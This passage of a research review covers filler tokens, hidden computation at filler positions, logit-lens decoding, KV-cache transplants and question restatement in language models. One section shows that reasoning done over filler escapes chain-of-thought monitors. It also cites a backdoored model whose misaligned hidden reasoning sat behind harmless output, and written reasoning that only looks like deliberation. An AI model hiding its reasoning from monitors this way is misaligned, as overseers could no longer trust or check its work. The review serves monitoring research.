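DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had not been trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, so the ability to use filler doesn't depend on that training. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model that did have such training, also benefits from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* tested it with an empty thinking section, so that it had to answer directly. Filler raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on sums of two facts and from 31% to 46% on the equations.

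When told to write the filler itself, the model did so without reasoning in words in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained only 4 points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

These gains are all relative to answering immediately, and they are smaller than the losses He and colleagues measured on competition problems when they replaced finished chains of thought with filler. Extra positions therefore can't explain most of a chain's value, though they could explain some of the benefit of a restatement or a wordy sentence.

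### Why the results disagree

The broadest comparison, in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, covers 13 models and 17 kinds of filler. Tasks included multiplying two four-digit numbers and evaluating an expression with five to seven nested operations. Each prompt contained ten solved examples. The table shows accuracy without filler and the change in percentage points when the numbers from 1 to 100 came before the answer.

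| Model | Nested arithmetic | Change | Multiplication | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | −0.6 | 92.0% | +3.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |
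| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |

With 1,000 problems per task, changes of two or three points could be chance. The larger changes are less likely to be, and they show that the effect of filler depends heavily on the task. DeepSeek V3.2 gained on multiplication but not on nested arithmetic. Kimi K2.5 also gained nothing on nested arithmetic, although it had gained 15 points on the equations in *Reading Between the Dots*. Testing open models only on nested arithmetic would miss these gains.

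One explanation is that a model needs some minimum ability at a task before filler can help. This fits the weakest models in the table, but ability alone can't explain all the results. DeepSeek V3.2 did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on nested arithmetic without filler, yet only Sonnet improved with it. Something about how developers trained these models must matter too, and nobody outside the companies can say what. GPT-5.5 got 99.8% of the nested arithmetic right without filler, so tests this easy can no longer show whether the strongest models use it.

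#### Examples in the prompt

Solved examples in the prompt can reverse the effect of filler on Qwen3-235B. On multiplication, counting filler raised the model's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9% with no examples, but lowered it from 70.3% to 67.9% with ten. Random numbers and the digits of pi tended to lower accuracy without examples and raise it with ten. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 kinds of filler lowered accuracy without examples, while all 17 raised it with ten, by 2.1 points on average.

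With 100 filler tokens and twenty examples, the average change across the 17 kinds was +0.1 points, with nine kinds helping and eight hurting. An average over many kinds of filler could therefore show no effect even if a few of them help. But choosing the best of the 17 after seeing the scores will exaggerate the benefit, since some will come out ahead by luck. Effects that recur across settings are better evidence. On a third task, counting the variables in a piece of code, every kind of filler helped the same model.

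A smaller set of tests in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) has the same problem. The researchers inserted slashes or question marks into mathematics prompts, tried several lengths and kept the best result for each symbol. On the MATH-500 competition problems, slashes raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 63.6% to 66.8%, while question marks lowered it to 58.2%. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, question marks helped more than slashes. There is little reason to think that either symbol reliably helps, because the gains are small and the researchers chose the lengths after seeing the results.

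#### What counts as an answer

Some of the most dramatic results probably reflect how the researchers scored the outputs. When animal names in the filler sharply lowered Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy, the model had stopped giving short answers and was producing very long outputs. This happened even when only a quarter of the filler was animal names and the rest was harmless. The model may still have been able to multiply as well as before, but it no longer answered in the required format.

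Scoring can also inflate a gain. When asked to write counting filler on nested arithmetic problems, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of cases, mostly on the harder problems. The researchers discarded those outputs, which left an easier set of problems, and accuracy appeared to rise from 61.7% to 91.7%.

The researchers could measure this distortion in Claude Opus 4.5 because its interface let them start the answer for the model, which prevented any written reasoning. With filler, its accuracy was 67.4% when they only discarded outputs that contained reasoning, and 57.0% when they prevented reasoning. Without filler it was 45.8%, so only discarding outputs would have roughly doubled the apparent gain. The researchers couldn't start the answer for Opus 4.6, so its 30-point gain is not a reliable measure of what filler does.

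The way a provider runs a model can affect accuracy more than filler does. On the same multiplication problems, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% right on the researchers' own machines and 99.3% right through a commercial service. Comparing results with and without filler is therefore useful only if the rest of the set-up stays the same.

#### Length and model size

More filler helps only up to a point. In *Reading Between the Dots*, accuracy rose with filler length, levelled off, and fell at very long lengths. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, found a much sharper fall in smaller open models, which they tested without solved examples. They put spaces, dots, dashes or other symbols before the word "Answer" in multiple-choice questions. With 512 spaces, Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.0% without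 filler. With 2,048 spaces it scored 32.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Such long runs of blank space are rare in training text, which probably explains the drop.

The smallest model gained the most. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved from 42.7% to 53.0% on a set of school science questions with 64 spaces as filler, and its largest gain in any setting was 12.4 points. Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters hardly changed. Jang and colleagues suggest that filler makes up for a small model's limited capacity.

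Their results only partly support this. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, is half the size of the Llama model that gained, but it did worse on MMLU with every number of spaces they tried. The largest model already answered 95% of the science questions correctly, so it had little room to improve. The scoring method could also explain the gains. Jang and colleagues took the most probable answer letter as the model's choice, and a weak model may tend to favour one letter. Filler could raise its score by weakening that tendency, without helping it work out the answer.

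They also tested saved copies of a 13-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, from different stages of its training. For most of pretraining, adding 64 line breaks lowered its accuracy on the science questions. The gap closed late in pretraining, and throughout instruction tuning the model scored about one point higher with the line breaks. The gain is small, but the direction of the change suggests that a model can learn to tolerate filler, and perhaps to use it, from ordinary training. That would help explain why the results changed after 2023, although the newer studies also chose tasks that suit filler better.

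### Training models on contentless tokens

Developers can also train a model to use such tokens, and the training signal seems to matter as much as it did for the small 3SUM networks. Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026), in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, add fixed blocks of special tokens after the question. In the first stage of training, the model must write the next step of a worked solution after each block without seeing the earlier written steps, so it has to keep track of the work in the blocks. In the second stage, it must give the final answer after each block. On grade-school arithmetic, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 models trained this way matched or beat existing methods of reasoning without text. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, rewarding only the final answer worked less well. Qwen3-235B soon began using a few kinds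 of filler more often, such as colours and fruits, but gained no lasting advantage from them. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, report that a model using an invented vocabulary can match its written reasoning with up to 11.6 times fewer tokens. But the model chooses each of these tokens and reads it back, so they are not strictly filler and can add serial depth.

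## What does a model compute at filler positions?

Higher accuracy after filler doesn't show what the network computed there. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the most obvious possibility, which is that the network does computation useful for the question at the dots, then retrieves the results from the KV cache at the answer position. *Reading Between the Dots* tests this account by measuring where the answer position attends, translating hidden states into words, and moving parts of the KV cache from one problem to another. Most of these tests used a compressed version of DeepSeek V3, which has about 60 layers.

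### Where the answer position reads from

The attention measurements used questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" With or without filler, the answer position gives 70% to 90% of its attention to the instructions and solved examples at the start of the prompt. Without filler, its attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, that share falls to 3% or 4%, while the filler gets 13% with 10 dots and 18% with 100. The dots give 5% to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and later dots give about a fifth of theirs to earlier ones. With filler, most of the information that reaches the answer position from the question seems to pass through the dots.

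This is weak evidence by itself, because each position's attention weights must add up to 100%. A hundred new tokens will therefore take some attention away from the question even if the network gets nothing useful from them.

### Reading hidden states as words

The network converts the hidden state at its last layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the network stopped there. The resulting scores often make sense because each layer only adds to the hidden state, so different layers represent tokens in much the same way. The lens is less reliable in the early layers.

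The researchers applied the lens to sums of two facts, such as the atomic number of tungsten (74) plus that of carbon (6). With ten dots, DeepSeek V3 got 244 of 1,000 such sums right. In those cases, the first number was easiest to read at the label "Filler:", just before the dots, where it was the top-scoring number 79% of the time at layer 50. The second number was easiest to read at one of the dots, where it scored highest 58% of the time. The sum appeared only in the last layers and was clearest at the answer position, where it scored highest 89% of the time. This layout suits the task, because the two lookups are independent and can happen in parallel, while the addition needs both results.

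When the model answered wrongly, the two facts usually still appeared in the filler region, but the sum was missing. The researchers added up each number's scores across the region and looked at the two highest totals. Both facts were in the top two for 55% of wrong answers and 34% of right ones, while the sum was in the top two for 2% of wrong answers and 22% of right ones. The figure for the facts is higher when the answer is wrong because the sum rarely takes one of the two places. Kimi K2 showed the same pattern.

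The presence of both facts is more informative than the absence of the correct sum. The last layers lead directly to the output, so a model that is about to give a different number will rarely show the correct one there. But the presence of both facts means that the lookups succeeded and the addition failed, which may be why filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task by only three points. When the model instead had to give a letter from a capital city's name, the city was harder to find in the hidden states after wrong answers, so some of those errors probably came from a failed lookup.

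### Moving the filler's contents between problems

A value may be readable in a hidden state without the network ever using it. To test whether the network uses it, the researchers paired problems that differed in one respect. Suppose the target problem asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and the donor asks for Elizabeth I's age at death plus 93, which is 162. After the model processes both, the researchers overwrite the target's KV cache with the donor's at the filler positions only, and let the model answer. If the filler carries nothing specific to the problem, the change should not make 162 any more likely.

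The table shows how the model ranked the donor's answer among possible next tokens before and after the transplant, and how often it gave that answer.

| What differs between the problems | Pairs | Dots | Rank before | Rank after | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact, in a fact plus a number | 500 | 100 | 96 | 11 | 13% |
| A computed value, in the equations | 409 | 100 | 236 | 15 | 6% |
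| The first fact, in a sum of two | 405 | 50 | 88 | 18 | 7% |
| The second fact, in a sum of two | 436 | 50 | 90 | 32 | 3% |

For sums of two facts, the researchers also transplanted only the 12 of 53 filler positions where the logit lens had found the first fact in more than 15% of examples. This moved the donor's answer up by 65 places, compared with 70 for the whole filler region. Transplanting the other 41 positions moved it up by 12 places and never produced the donor's answer. For the second fact, transplanting 16 positions gave 85% of the full effect. The positions identified by the lens therefore accounted for most of the effect.

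These experiments show that the filler positions hold information specific to the problem and that the answer depends on it. But complete swaps were a minority. On the equations, the transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of pairs, mostly to an answer that was neither the target's nor the donor's. This makes sense because the model can still read the target's question, which conflicts with the transplanted information.

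The transplants don't prove that the network had already worked out the value at the dots. If the dots held only a copy of the name "Elizabeth I", moving them would also make 162 more likely. The lens results make that explanation less plausible. On the equations, the intermediate value was among the five top-scoring numbers in the filler for 95% of examples, while the prompt number the model had to derive it from was among them for only 22%. But that comparison covers only the upper half of the layers, and the lower layers could still hold a copy of the prompt.

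The transplants also do not measure how much of the accuracy gain comes from the stored values. If a model uses the dots for its computation, changing the values stored there will make it less accurate, even if it could have done the same computation elsewhere.

### The same equations with no filler, with dots and in writing

In the equations example with *bec* and *cad*, the model has to work through the values 50, 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. *Reading Between the Dots* uses the logit lens to compare where these values appear under three conditions, with 500 examples in each.

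With no filler, the values appear at the answer position, with the early ones in lower layers and the answer near the top. With 25 dots, they appear in the same layer order but are spread across the dots. With written steps, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it.

We would expect this from the limit on serial depth. A written "79" enters again at the first layer, but a 79 computed at a dot and never written out is available only to higher layers. Computation over filler therefore resembles a single forward pass spread over more positions. The researchers describe the comparison as a visual summary of one task, and averages over 500 examples could hide different patterns in individual examples.

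It isn't clear why spreading out the same sequence of steps nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these equations. The answer position may have too much to compute at once, because it also has to follow the format and process the solved examples. Several dots could also attempt the same step, so that a failure at one matters less. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, a LessWrong post, describes another way extra positions could help with steps that look serial. If the second step depends on the result of the first, the network can compute the second step for every possible result in parallel and discard all but one. The computation this requires grows quickly, and nobody has shown that these models do it.

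*The Temporal Residual* (2026) makes filler add serial steps by giving a pretrained model a state that it carries from each token position to the next. The researchers fine-tuned models with and without this state, replacing part of the written reasoning with filler. Filler then raised accuracy by 10 points in the model with the state and lowered it in the standard model. Setting the state to zero at the filler positions removed the gain. In this set-up, extra positions alone couldn't make up for the missing text in the standard model.

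### Gains that don't depend on the question

Computation on the question can't explain every gain from filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* repeated the multiplication test without solved examples, where counting tokens had raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy to 60.9%, but blocked the filler from attending to any earlier text. Accuracy was still 60.7%, although the filler could no longer hold any information about the problem. The paper suggests that the extra tokens may have changed how attention was distributed or shifted the positions of later tokens.

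*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* offers a more detailed account of how this might work. Extra tokens take a small share of attention, which weakens the signal that each later token receives from the rest of the prompt. Because the extra tokens are identical, they also add nearly the same vector to each of those later tokens. Together, these effects leave fewer of the network's internal values close to zero in the first layer. The researchers report similar improvements from shifting such values directly, without adding tokens. But they put the filler before the question, and filler there had no effect on DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2. The account may explain small gains, but not why DeepSeek V3's answers changed when researchers moved the contents of particular dots.

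The same Qwen model behaved more like DeepSeek V3 when it had to count the variables in a piece of code. Animal names as filler helped a lot on this task, and Fibonacci numbers helped little. The more helpful filler also carried more information about the answer. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct answer from the hidden states averaged over the filler. At layer 75, the probe was right 70% of the time with animal names, 55% with Fibonacci numbers, and 56% with no filler. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

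They also copied hidden states from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time. Copying at any tested layer up to 30 recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy, but copying from layer 70 upwards recovered nothing. The success at the lowest layers is unsurprising, since replacing the hidden states there is almost the same as replacing the tokens. The failure at the highest layers is more informative, because it suggests that the answer position had already received the necessary information from lower layers.

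### Decoding the values without knowing them

The logit-lens results above depend on knowing which number to look for. An auditor usually wouldn't know this, so *Reading Between the Dots* also tries to recover the intermediate values without labels or training. The procedure applies the lens at every filler position in the upper half of the network. It subtracts each token's average score over many similar problems, which removes tokens that always score highly, such as formatting. Then it adds up each token's remaining scores and keeps the 50 highest-scoring tokens.

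For one question that asked for the sum of two facts, the list included the Chinese character for boron, "Neptune", "93", "5", "Np" and "uranium". A reader who knows some chemistry could guess from this list that the question involved boron and neptunium, whose atomic numbers are 5 and 93. The researchers gave each list to a second language model, without the question or the answer, and asked what the first model had been thinking about.

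The table shows how often the right value was one of the two highest-scoring tokens of its type, and how often it was among the first two guesses of the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For sums of two facts, both values had to be in the top two. The figures cover only problems that the model answered correctly.

| Task | Model | Without a judge | With a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 94% |
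| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 82% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 74% | 90% |
| A letter in a name to be looked up | DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 93% |
| A letter in a name to be looked up | Kimi K2 | 62% | 90% |
| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% |

To check whether a judge could score well by guessing what such problems usually contain, the researchers gave it the list from a different problem of the same type. Its accuracy fell to about 1%. On sums of two facts, they also removed everything except the numbers. The judge then did no better than taking the top two, so its advantage had come from words such as the names of elements.

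In a third control, the researchers kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones. Accuracy fell to 39% for DeepSeek V3 and 28% for Kimi K2. In those 39% of cases, the judge named the two numbers they had removed, presumably by recognising the elements, so their conclusion that it selects numbers from the list and doesn't generate them is too strong. The 82% figure therefore measures what an informed reader can infer from the hidden states, and the 35% figure is closer to what the lens shows directly.

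The procedure also needs more prior knowledge than "without labels" suggests. The judge's instructions specified whether to look for one number, two numbers or a name, and the subtraction step needs a batch of similar problems. All the tasks split into separate steps whose results have short names. The lens can't detect computation in attention patterns or in parts of the hidden state that don't correspond to vocabulary. A plan or an intention to deceive might not correspond to any one token. The researchers also didn't test models that had learned to disguise their computation.

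### Monitoring a model by reading its text

Developers who want to catch misconduct can have a person or another model read the chain of thought. This can't reveal computation over filler, because the dots are the same for every question. The hidden states do differ between questions, and on these simple tasks a method that takes fairly little compute recovers most of the intermediate values from them. Monitoring computation over filler therefore requires access to the network's internals, which developers have but outside users of closed models generally do not.

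*Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) recovered the characters hidden behind filler by looking at the model's other high-scoring tokens. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) provides some related evidence from another kind of hidden reasoning. It describes an experiment on a model with a planted backdoor that reasons by feeding back hidden states instead of words. A probe on those states detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked harmless.

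Ordinary prose can also be a poor guide to what the model has computed. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* compared the written reasoning of large reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, with what probes could read from their hidden states. The probes often showed that the model had settled on an answer while the text still read like deliberation, especially early in the reasoning on easier tasks. A monitor who reads only the text could mistake those sentences for the computation that produced the answer.

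## Does restating the question improve the answer?

A restated question gives a model extra positions, as filler does, but those positions also contain useful text. Restatement is far more common than filler, because many reasoning models begin their chain of thought by restating the problem.

### Why a second copy can help

In the pencil problem, "4 boxes of 12 pencils" comes before the question of how many pencils go into each bag. The model can't attend to later text, so its hidden states at "4" and "12" can't reflect the question. If the problem appears twice, the second "4" and "12" come after a complete copy, so the model can process them with the question already available.

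Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, work out how much each extra copy of the sequence adds. They divide the table of attention weights into blocks, one for each pair of copies. The block is full where a later copy attends to an earlier one, because every token in the later copy can attend to every token in the earlier one. It is about half full where a copy attends to itself, and empty where an earlier copy would have to attend to a later one, which it can't do. With *k* copies, the full blocks make up (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1) of the non-empty blocks, which is a third for two copies and half for three.

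The answer position comes last, so it can attend to the whole prompt even when nothing is repeated. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, argue that this isn't enough, because all the comparing then has to happen at that one position. They gave multiple-choice reading tests to 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and answer options, and 54.5% when it came after them. The lower figure is close to what the models scored with no passage.

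Unfamiliarity with the unusual order doesn't seem to explain the gap. The gap was about the same before and after instruction tuning, and five solved examples in that order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. In Flan-T5 models, which process the prompt with attention in both directions, the gap was 2.3 points. In BERT and similar models it was almost zero, though a model performing at chance would show no gap either.

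Interventions on the models that had the gap are better evidence. Ok and Lee took the hidden states of the options from runs with the passage first and copied them into runs with the passage last, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2. When they instead blocked the options from attending to the passage in passage-first runs, accuracy fell to 42.5%. This is well below the 54.5% of passage-last runs, so the block probably also impaired the models in other ways.

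Letting the models think step by step also narrowed the gap between the two orders, from 14.7 points to 7.5, presumably because the reasoning comes after both the options and the passage and can draw on both.

### The input-doubling loophole

A theoretical result from Tomlinson and colleagues suggests that a second copy can be far more powerful than this. Their BAPO model limits how much information can cross from one part of a text to the next. According to their proposition, if the input is *x* | *x*, two copies of a string with a divider between them, a BAPO can answer any yes-or-no question about *x* with a one-bit summary of the earlier part and no tokens from it.

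The proof splits the input at an arbitrary point. If the divider is in the earlier part, that part contains the whole first copy, which is enough to compute the answer and pass it on as the one bit. Otherwise, the later part contains the whole second copy and needs nothing from the earlier part.

The argument works however hard the question is, because a BAPO limits the information that crosses the split, not the computation on either side. It would even cover questions that no computer can decide, such as whether an arbitrary program ever halts. It would also imply that a model could decide any question about an input of *n* tokens with a chain of *n* + 1 tokens, most of which copy the input.

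Tomlinson and colleagues treat this as a loophole in their model. They close it by requiring that a machine with the same limits could also have produced the summary, so the earlier part can't use hidden computation to solve a hard problem and pass on the result. Their lower bounds on chain length hold with or without this requirement.

For real transformers, the proposition implies that a second copy of the question makes it easier to bring distant parts of the prompt together, but the network still has to work out the answer in the same number of layers. Repetition should therefore help most on tasks like finding an item in a list, and least on long calculations. This fits He and colleagues' finding that, in competition mathematics, repeating the question was little better than an empty chain of thought.

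### Repeating the question in the prompt

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added "Read the question again:" and a second copy of the question to the prompts of two OpenAI models. On seven sets of arithmetic problems, davinci-003 gained 3.8 points on average when it answered directly and 2.2 when it reasoned step by step. ChatGPT improved in 71% of its tests but lost 4.3 points on a set of algebra problems when answering directly. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at two or three readings and then declined. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model shown the question many times may start repeating it instead of answering it. They also liken re-reading to using a deeper network, although a second copy adds width rather than depth.

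*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, telling them not to reason. Repeating the whole prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 tests and significantly worsened them in none. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance would produce only about seven significant results, and some of those would be losses. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the benefit in these models came from the content of the copy.

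The gains were also larger where the causal-attention explanation predicts. Repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question than when they came after it. The researchers also designed a task to show the effect, in which the model had to name the 25th person in a list of 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21% right with one copy and 97% with two. With one copy, the model processes the whole list before it reaches the part of the prompt that gives the position.

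Greenblatt's tests of newer models complicate this, because both filler and extra copies of the problem helped those models. Some of the gain from a copy could therefore come from the extra positions alone. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how this could happen with an experiment on models that read both images and text. They put a block of text after an image and a question, and let the answer position attend only to that block and the word "Answer:". The block could attend to everything before it.

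| Model | Gain from a copy of the question | Gain from spaces | Gain from dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 38.8 | 40.9 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.1 | 32.2 | −0.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30.9 | 29.2 | 31.1 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 20.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

The gains are in percentage points over a baseline in which the model can use only the word "Answer:". In three of these models, blank spaces carried about as much useful information as a copy of the question. In the fourth, only the copy worked. The test measures what a model can store at those positions when it has no other source of information. When the models answered normally, adding spaces helped their reasoning much less than these figures suggest.

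#### More than two copies

In the tests by Leviathan and colleagues, three copies usually worked about as well as two, but often much better on the list tasks. Kukić and colleagues found a clearer benefit from further copies when they fine-tuned models to label every word in a sentence, for instance as part of a person's name. Qwen3-4B did best with nine copies in total. The researchers suggest that more copies help here because each word needs its own label, whereas a single answer needs only one good summary of the text.

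The researchers also compared repetition with removing the restriction on attention, so that every word could attend to the whole sentence directly. Repetition had the higher average score in all seven models, though sometimes by very little. If access to later words were the only benefit, removing the restriction should have worked just as well, so the extra processing at the repeated positions may help too. But the comparison favours repetition somewhat, because they report the best number of copies for each model, and a network trained with the restriction may not adapt well to losing it.

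#### When the model can also reason in writing

Repeating a text prompt helps much less when the model writes out its reasoning. Leviathan and colleagues ran 28 tests that asked models to think step by step. Repetition helped significantly in five, hurt significantly in one, and made no significant difference in the other 22. At their threshold, chance could account for up to about three of the six significant results. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-32B on five text benchmarks, where repetition raised scores by 3.1 points when the model answered directly but by only 0.7 when the prompt allowed reasoning.

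Leviathan and colleagues expect this because reasoning often starts by repeating the prompt, so the model already provides a second copy. Neither paper tested this explanation by stopping the model from restating the question. Any reasoning comes after the full question and can draw on all of it, so the restatement may not be the part that matters.

The result for images gives the explanation some indirect support. Repeating both the image and the question raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's average score by 1.3 points when it answered directly and by 1.4 when it could reason. Although a model can restate a question in words, it can't write out the image again, so only a second copy in the prompt lets the network process the image after the question.

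A copy of the question in the prompt also takes less time to process than one the model writes, because the network can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel. Leviathan and colleagues measured no increase in response time, except for Claude models with very long prompts. They propose training reasoning models on repeated prompts so that the models might stop repeating the question themselves, but they have not tried it.

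### When the model restates the question itself

Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes as Anchors*, studied the restatements of the question that reasoning models write without being asked. They trained a small classifier to detect these restatements, given the question and the first 32 words of the trace. The classifier detected a restatement at the start of 71% to 86% of GSM8K traces, depending on which of three open models wrote them.

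Most of the analysis concerns DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. It got 63.8% of problems right when it restated the question and 57.2% when it didn't. This difference could arise even if restating the question had no effect, since the model may restate some kinds of problem more often than others.

The openings they classed as restatements averaged 219 tokens, but when they later edited solutions to GSM8K problems, the versions with a restatement were only 39 tokens longer on average than those without one. The 219 tokens therefore probably include some of the actual reasoning.

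#### A cue to look back

To test for a causal effect, Hao and colleagues took GSM8K traces that had led to a wrong answer and cut each one in half. The model then continued from the cut, either directly or after the words "now I need to look back at the question again:".

| Model | Correct without the cue | Correct with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3% | 29.3% |
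| Qwen3-8B-Base | 10.6% | 10.6% |

Qwen3-8B-Base is the pretrained model before instruction and reasoning training, and the researchers suggest that it hasn't learned to act on such a cue.

The researchers call this reinserting a restatement, but the inserted words prompt the model to return to the question without repeating any of it. They report that the models did return to the original quantities, but "let me check that again" might have had the same effect. Testing a different phrase of the same length would have shown whether mentioning the question mattered. The experiment also covers only failed traces, where any change of direction might help and there is no correct answer to lose. The percentages for the two models that improved are consistent with samples as small as 164 problems each. At that size, the cue would have produced a net gain of 17 correct answers in one model and 13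 in the other.

Another method comes closer to actually restating the question. After the model had produced some reasoning, the researchers added a reminder to look back, followed by the question itself. On two sets of competition problems, this worked better than adding generic words such as "So" and "Hmm". That makes it less likely that any interruption would have worked, but the researchers tested only one model.

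#### Attention to the opening

Hao and colleagues argue that a restatement helps by refocusing attention on the problem. In the last layer, 13.7% of the attention from tokens in correct traces went to the opening of the trace, compared with 10.4% in wrong traces. Attention to the original question differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The gap in attention to the opening was also clear in the middle layers.

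Restating the question seems to contribute little to the gap in attention between correct and wrong traces. Among correct traces, attention to the opening was 13.7% when it restated the question and 13.3% when it didn't. Among wrong traces, the figures were 10.5% and 9.9%. Length is one possible explanation for the gap. If the model writes less on problems it finds easy, the opening makes up a larger share of the text and would receive more attention for that reason alone.

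The researchers also measured how predictable the rest of the reasoning was to the model with and without the restatement. The restatement made the reasoning more predictable, and the effect was slightly larger in wrong traces than in correct ones. It may lead the model to assign a higher probability to whatever follows, including mistakes.

#### Training with and without the opening

In their last main experiment, Hao and colleagues fine-tuned three models on correct GSM8K solutions written by a larger model. In one version of the training data, the solutions opened with a restatement of the question, which was removed in the other version. The table gives accuracy after training with the restatement, then without it. Strict scoring requires the answer in a set format, while flexible scoring is more lenient. MathQA is a multiple-choice test that the models had not trained on.

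| Model | GSM8K, strict | GSM8K, flexible | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 94.2% / 90.8% | 94.2% / 90.8% | 58.8% / 47.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.1% / 90.3% | 93.4% / 90.1% | 53.7% / 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 78.2% / 80.5% | 79.7% / 79.5% | 34.8% / 31.4% |

Both Qwen models did better with the restatement. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model lost 2.3 points under strict scoring and gained almost nothing under flexible scoring, so it could learn to skip the restatement there with little or no loss of accuracy. It did gain on MathQA. The paper also reports gains on MATH, a large set of competition problems, but those scores are hard to interpret. Qwen3-8B scored 0.8% there before fine-tuning, probably because the scoring program failed to recognise its answers.

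The two sets of training data may differ in more than the opening. When the larger model added a restatement, its instructions also included repeating the question or key parts of it several times during the reasoning. The solutions with restatements were also longer, at 175 tokens versus 136, and there was no length-matched control. The results suggest that training on restatements can help some models, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from the opening sentence.

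### Looking back too often

Returning to the question can also waste tokens. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a model forms a quick guess, which they call an internal bias, when it reads a question, and that it keeps reconsidering its reasoning if the result disagrees with that guess. To measure this bias, they had each model answer 64 times without reasoning and compared those answers with the one it reached by reasoning. Across three models and three of their tasks, problems with larger disagreement had traces 21% to 43% longer than those with smaller disagreement.

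Harder problems could produce both bad guesses and long traces. But in the results that Dang and colleagues broke down further, the models took about as long to reach their first answer whether the disagreement was large or small, and the extra length came afterwards. The researchers also changed the guesses directly, by fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on statements of the answer to letter-counting problems. After training on wrong statements, the model reasoned for 455 tokens, compared with 356 after training on wrong statements about other problems. After training on correct statements, it reasoned for 412 tokens, compared with 601 after training on correct statements about other problems.

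They then removed the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached its first answer, and let it continue from its own reasoning.

| Task | Accuracy, question kept | Accuracy, question removed | Reduction in text after the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting, English | 93.8% | 93.2% | 31% |
| Letter counting, Chinese | 73.4% | 72.9% | 36% |
| KnowLogic, logic puzzles | 27.2% | 29.3% | 33% |
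| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 66.7% | 53% |
| AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 46.7% | 34% |

Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the gains in the last two rows amount to one and three extra correct answers. The researchers attribute the improvements mainly to traces that would otherwise have repeated the same text without finishing. The results are better evidence that removing the question did little harm than that it made the model more accurate.

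On the letter-counting task, attention to the question was also more than four times its usual level when the model began to reconsider. Dang and colleagues think this attention reactivates the initial guess. But a model properly checking its answer would also need to attend to the question, so the attention pattern can't show whether the model is checking its answer or returning to its guess.

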